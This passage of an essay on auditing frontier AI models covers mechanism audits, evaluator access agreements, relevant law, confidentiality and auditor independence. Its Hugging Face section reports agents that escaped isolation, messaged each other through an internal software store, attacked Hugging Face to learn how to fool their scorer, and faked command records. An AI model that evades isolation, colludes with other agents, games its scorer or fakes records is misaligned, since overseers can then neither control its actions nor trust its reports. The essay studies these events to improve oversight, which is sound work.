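The critics are right about the promise, but some of the missing access matters more than the rest for a mechanism audit. Slack messages could show that a developer had tried several interventions and reported the best one, or had changed the model after the audit, but they couldn't replace an ablation.

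### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, a limit that Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

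METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still can't weigh the evidence for themselves. METR notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

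A certificate for a mechanism might remain more useful after redaction than this kind of assessment. Its conclusion follows from a fixed rule applied to a series of successes and failures, and publishing the rule and the results would reveal little about how to train a model. A developer would have more reason to hide the direction, the layer, or details of the training data. If it hid these, other people with access couldn't repeat the experiment from the public report. One solution would be to publish a cryptographic commitment to the hidden details, so that a later auditor could confirm they were testing the same component.

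### Changing activations and publishing the result

None of these five arrangements, as announced, explicitly gives an outsider the right to change activations in a closed model and publish the results, so a developer could honour all five without anyone ablating a component. Goodfire's agreement comes closest, because analysing internals would normally include interventions and Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Apollo's access to checkpoints, tools and compute might also allow interventions. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to use the same interpretability tools as Anthropic's researchers.

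Time shouldn't be the obstacle. The refusal certificates of He and colleagues each needed at most 200 live trials, and even with a search for candidates, a narrow claim about refusal could easily fit into a six-week pilot. What the auditor would need is written permission for five things:

1. To read and overwrite the activations that the claim names, in the released version of the model.
2. To draw the prompts and random controls after the developer has committed to the weights.
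3. To run the same intervention on a control task.
4. To publish the number of trials, the outcomes and the wording of the claim, including a failure to certify it.
5. To compare the audited model with the served one, then and later.

The fourth permission matters because a developer that could suppress failures could ask several auditors to test the same claim and release only the successes. A redaction clause limited to confidential information should not allow this, but registering the audit publicly before the trials begin would be safer.

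Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the developer retrains the model in the meantime, the certificate may describe weights no longer in use when it is published. The audit report should therefore give the date of the trials.

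### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can learn a great deal without examining a model's internals. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the July attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

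OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

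The investigators tested whether OpenAI's data were complete. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. An auditor who receives activations or trial results from a developer could use similar spot checks.

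However, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't prompt. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't change one part of an agent's situation, such as a request from another agent, and see whether the agent still joined the attack. They had to infer motives from the agents' actions and written reasoning.

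The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. These were usually small, obvious tests by the agents, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones.

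The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also redacted some context about how the research model had been trained and used. The resulting account of the behaviour is detailed and useful, and it shows that outsiders can learn something important without full access. But it contains no causal evidence about any component of the model, and the investigators had no way to collect any.

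METR had earlier proposed much deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with classifiers. It also suggests "ablation tests", which would remove some of the training data, rather than a component of the finished model, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

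### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor or to give one any particular access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure.

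The governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, and *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditor access as becoming a legal obligation. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a proposal. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives auditors no right of access.

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also commit to giving outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access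 would make behavioural tests much more informative, but it doesn't allow evaluators to overwrite activations.

The AI Act itself may offer a stronger route to access. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026. The article doesn't mention activations, but a request for appropriate technical means could plausibly include a service that runs interventions. But the experts would work for the Commission, so the article wouldn't give other auditors a right of access.

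A developer might satisfy a right to "access the model" by providing documents and an interface that accepts prompts, but neither would let an auditor test a circuit. A law meant to support audits of mechanisms would have to name the operations the auditor may perform, such as reading and replacing activations, but it need not require the developer to hand over the weights.

Some people want compulsory investigations after serious incidents. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the investigation's restrictive terms. Compulsory investigations would prevent a company from choosing the questions, but they would happen only after something had gone wrong,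 whereas a certificate should ideally come before deployment.

### Levels of assurance

"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits and endorsed the Illinois bill.

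These levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. "Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations" (Charnock and colleagues) grades the evaluator's access, and only its highest level, white-box access, would clearly allow interventions on components. A mechanism audit needs to specify both the level of confidence and the level of access. An auditor with complete white-box access for one afternoon could still have no evidence about the model served a month later, and an auditor who monitored a service continuously could still never learn which component causes a behaviour.

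The agreements of autumn 2026 do not fit either scale well. Transluce can read raw chains of thought and private safety documents, which is more than ordinary black-box access, but it has only six weeks. METR has broader and longer access at Anthropic, but readers of its first assessment saw less than half of the most informative evidence. A single level for each company would hide these differences, so an audit report should list the permissions. Transluce plans to do this with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for reporting the conditions under which evaluators work.

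### Confidentiality

Developers give reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. Anyone who copied the weights could also run the model without its safeguards. Privacy is also a concern, because a certificate about ordinary use needs prompts like those real users write, which can contain personal information.

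These concerns justify controls on what leaves the company more than they justify a ban on interventions. Secure hardware and remote experiments that return only outcomes can protect the weights and the auditor's prompts. The developer could protect private conversations by running the auditor's sampling code without showing the auditor the text, as in EleutherAI's document search. Each solution requires the auditor to trust something else, such as the developer's software or the hardware maker, and the audit report would have to disclose that.

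Disputes also need someone other than the developer to settle them. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete report, so at least one body will have the evidence behind any redactions. But because the committee is part of the Foundation, regulators and users might reasonably want an outside arbiter.

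### Embedded and independent auditors

An auditor inside the company can learn things that an outsider would not know to ask about, but also depends more on the company. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also controls the workspace, the devices and any extra access. A company that disliked an auditor's report could decline to renew the arrangement without breaking any promise about publication.

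*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that some of these relationships would probably count as conflicts of interest under the rules for accountants.

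Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The two investigators from METR and their colleague from Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face work. These conditions remove the most obvious financial incentives but don't address friendships, future jobs or the fear of losing access. OpenAI's protocols address some of these through conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

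The objection that METR's authority is revocable seems the strongest, because it applies no matter how honest the evaluators are. A resident bank examiner has legal powers that the bank can't withdraw, whereas METR's authority comes from an agreement with Anthropic. The comparison with bank examiners is therefore more accurate about where METR's staff work than about their power.

Dividing the work of a mechanism audit could limit the developer's influence over it. An embedded team could find candidate components and run the interventions, while a separate organisation with no access to the developer's offices registers the claim, draws the prompts and random controls, and calculates the result. The embedded team would know the system, and the outside organisation would be harder for the developer to influence. Neither could choose a favourable test after seeing the results. In EconoTimes'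 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team with its own access could repeat the interventions, which would be a better check on the first team's independence than a declaration of interests.
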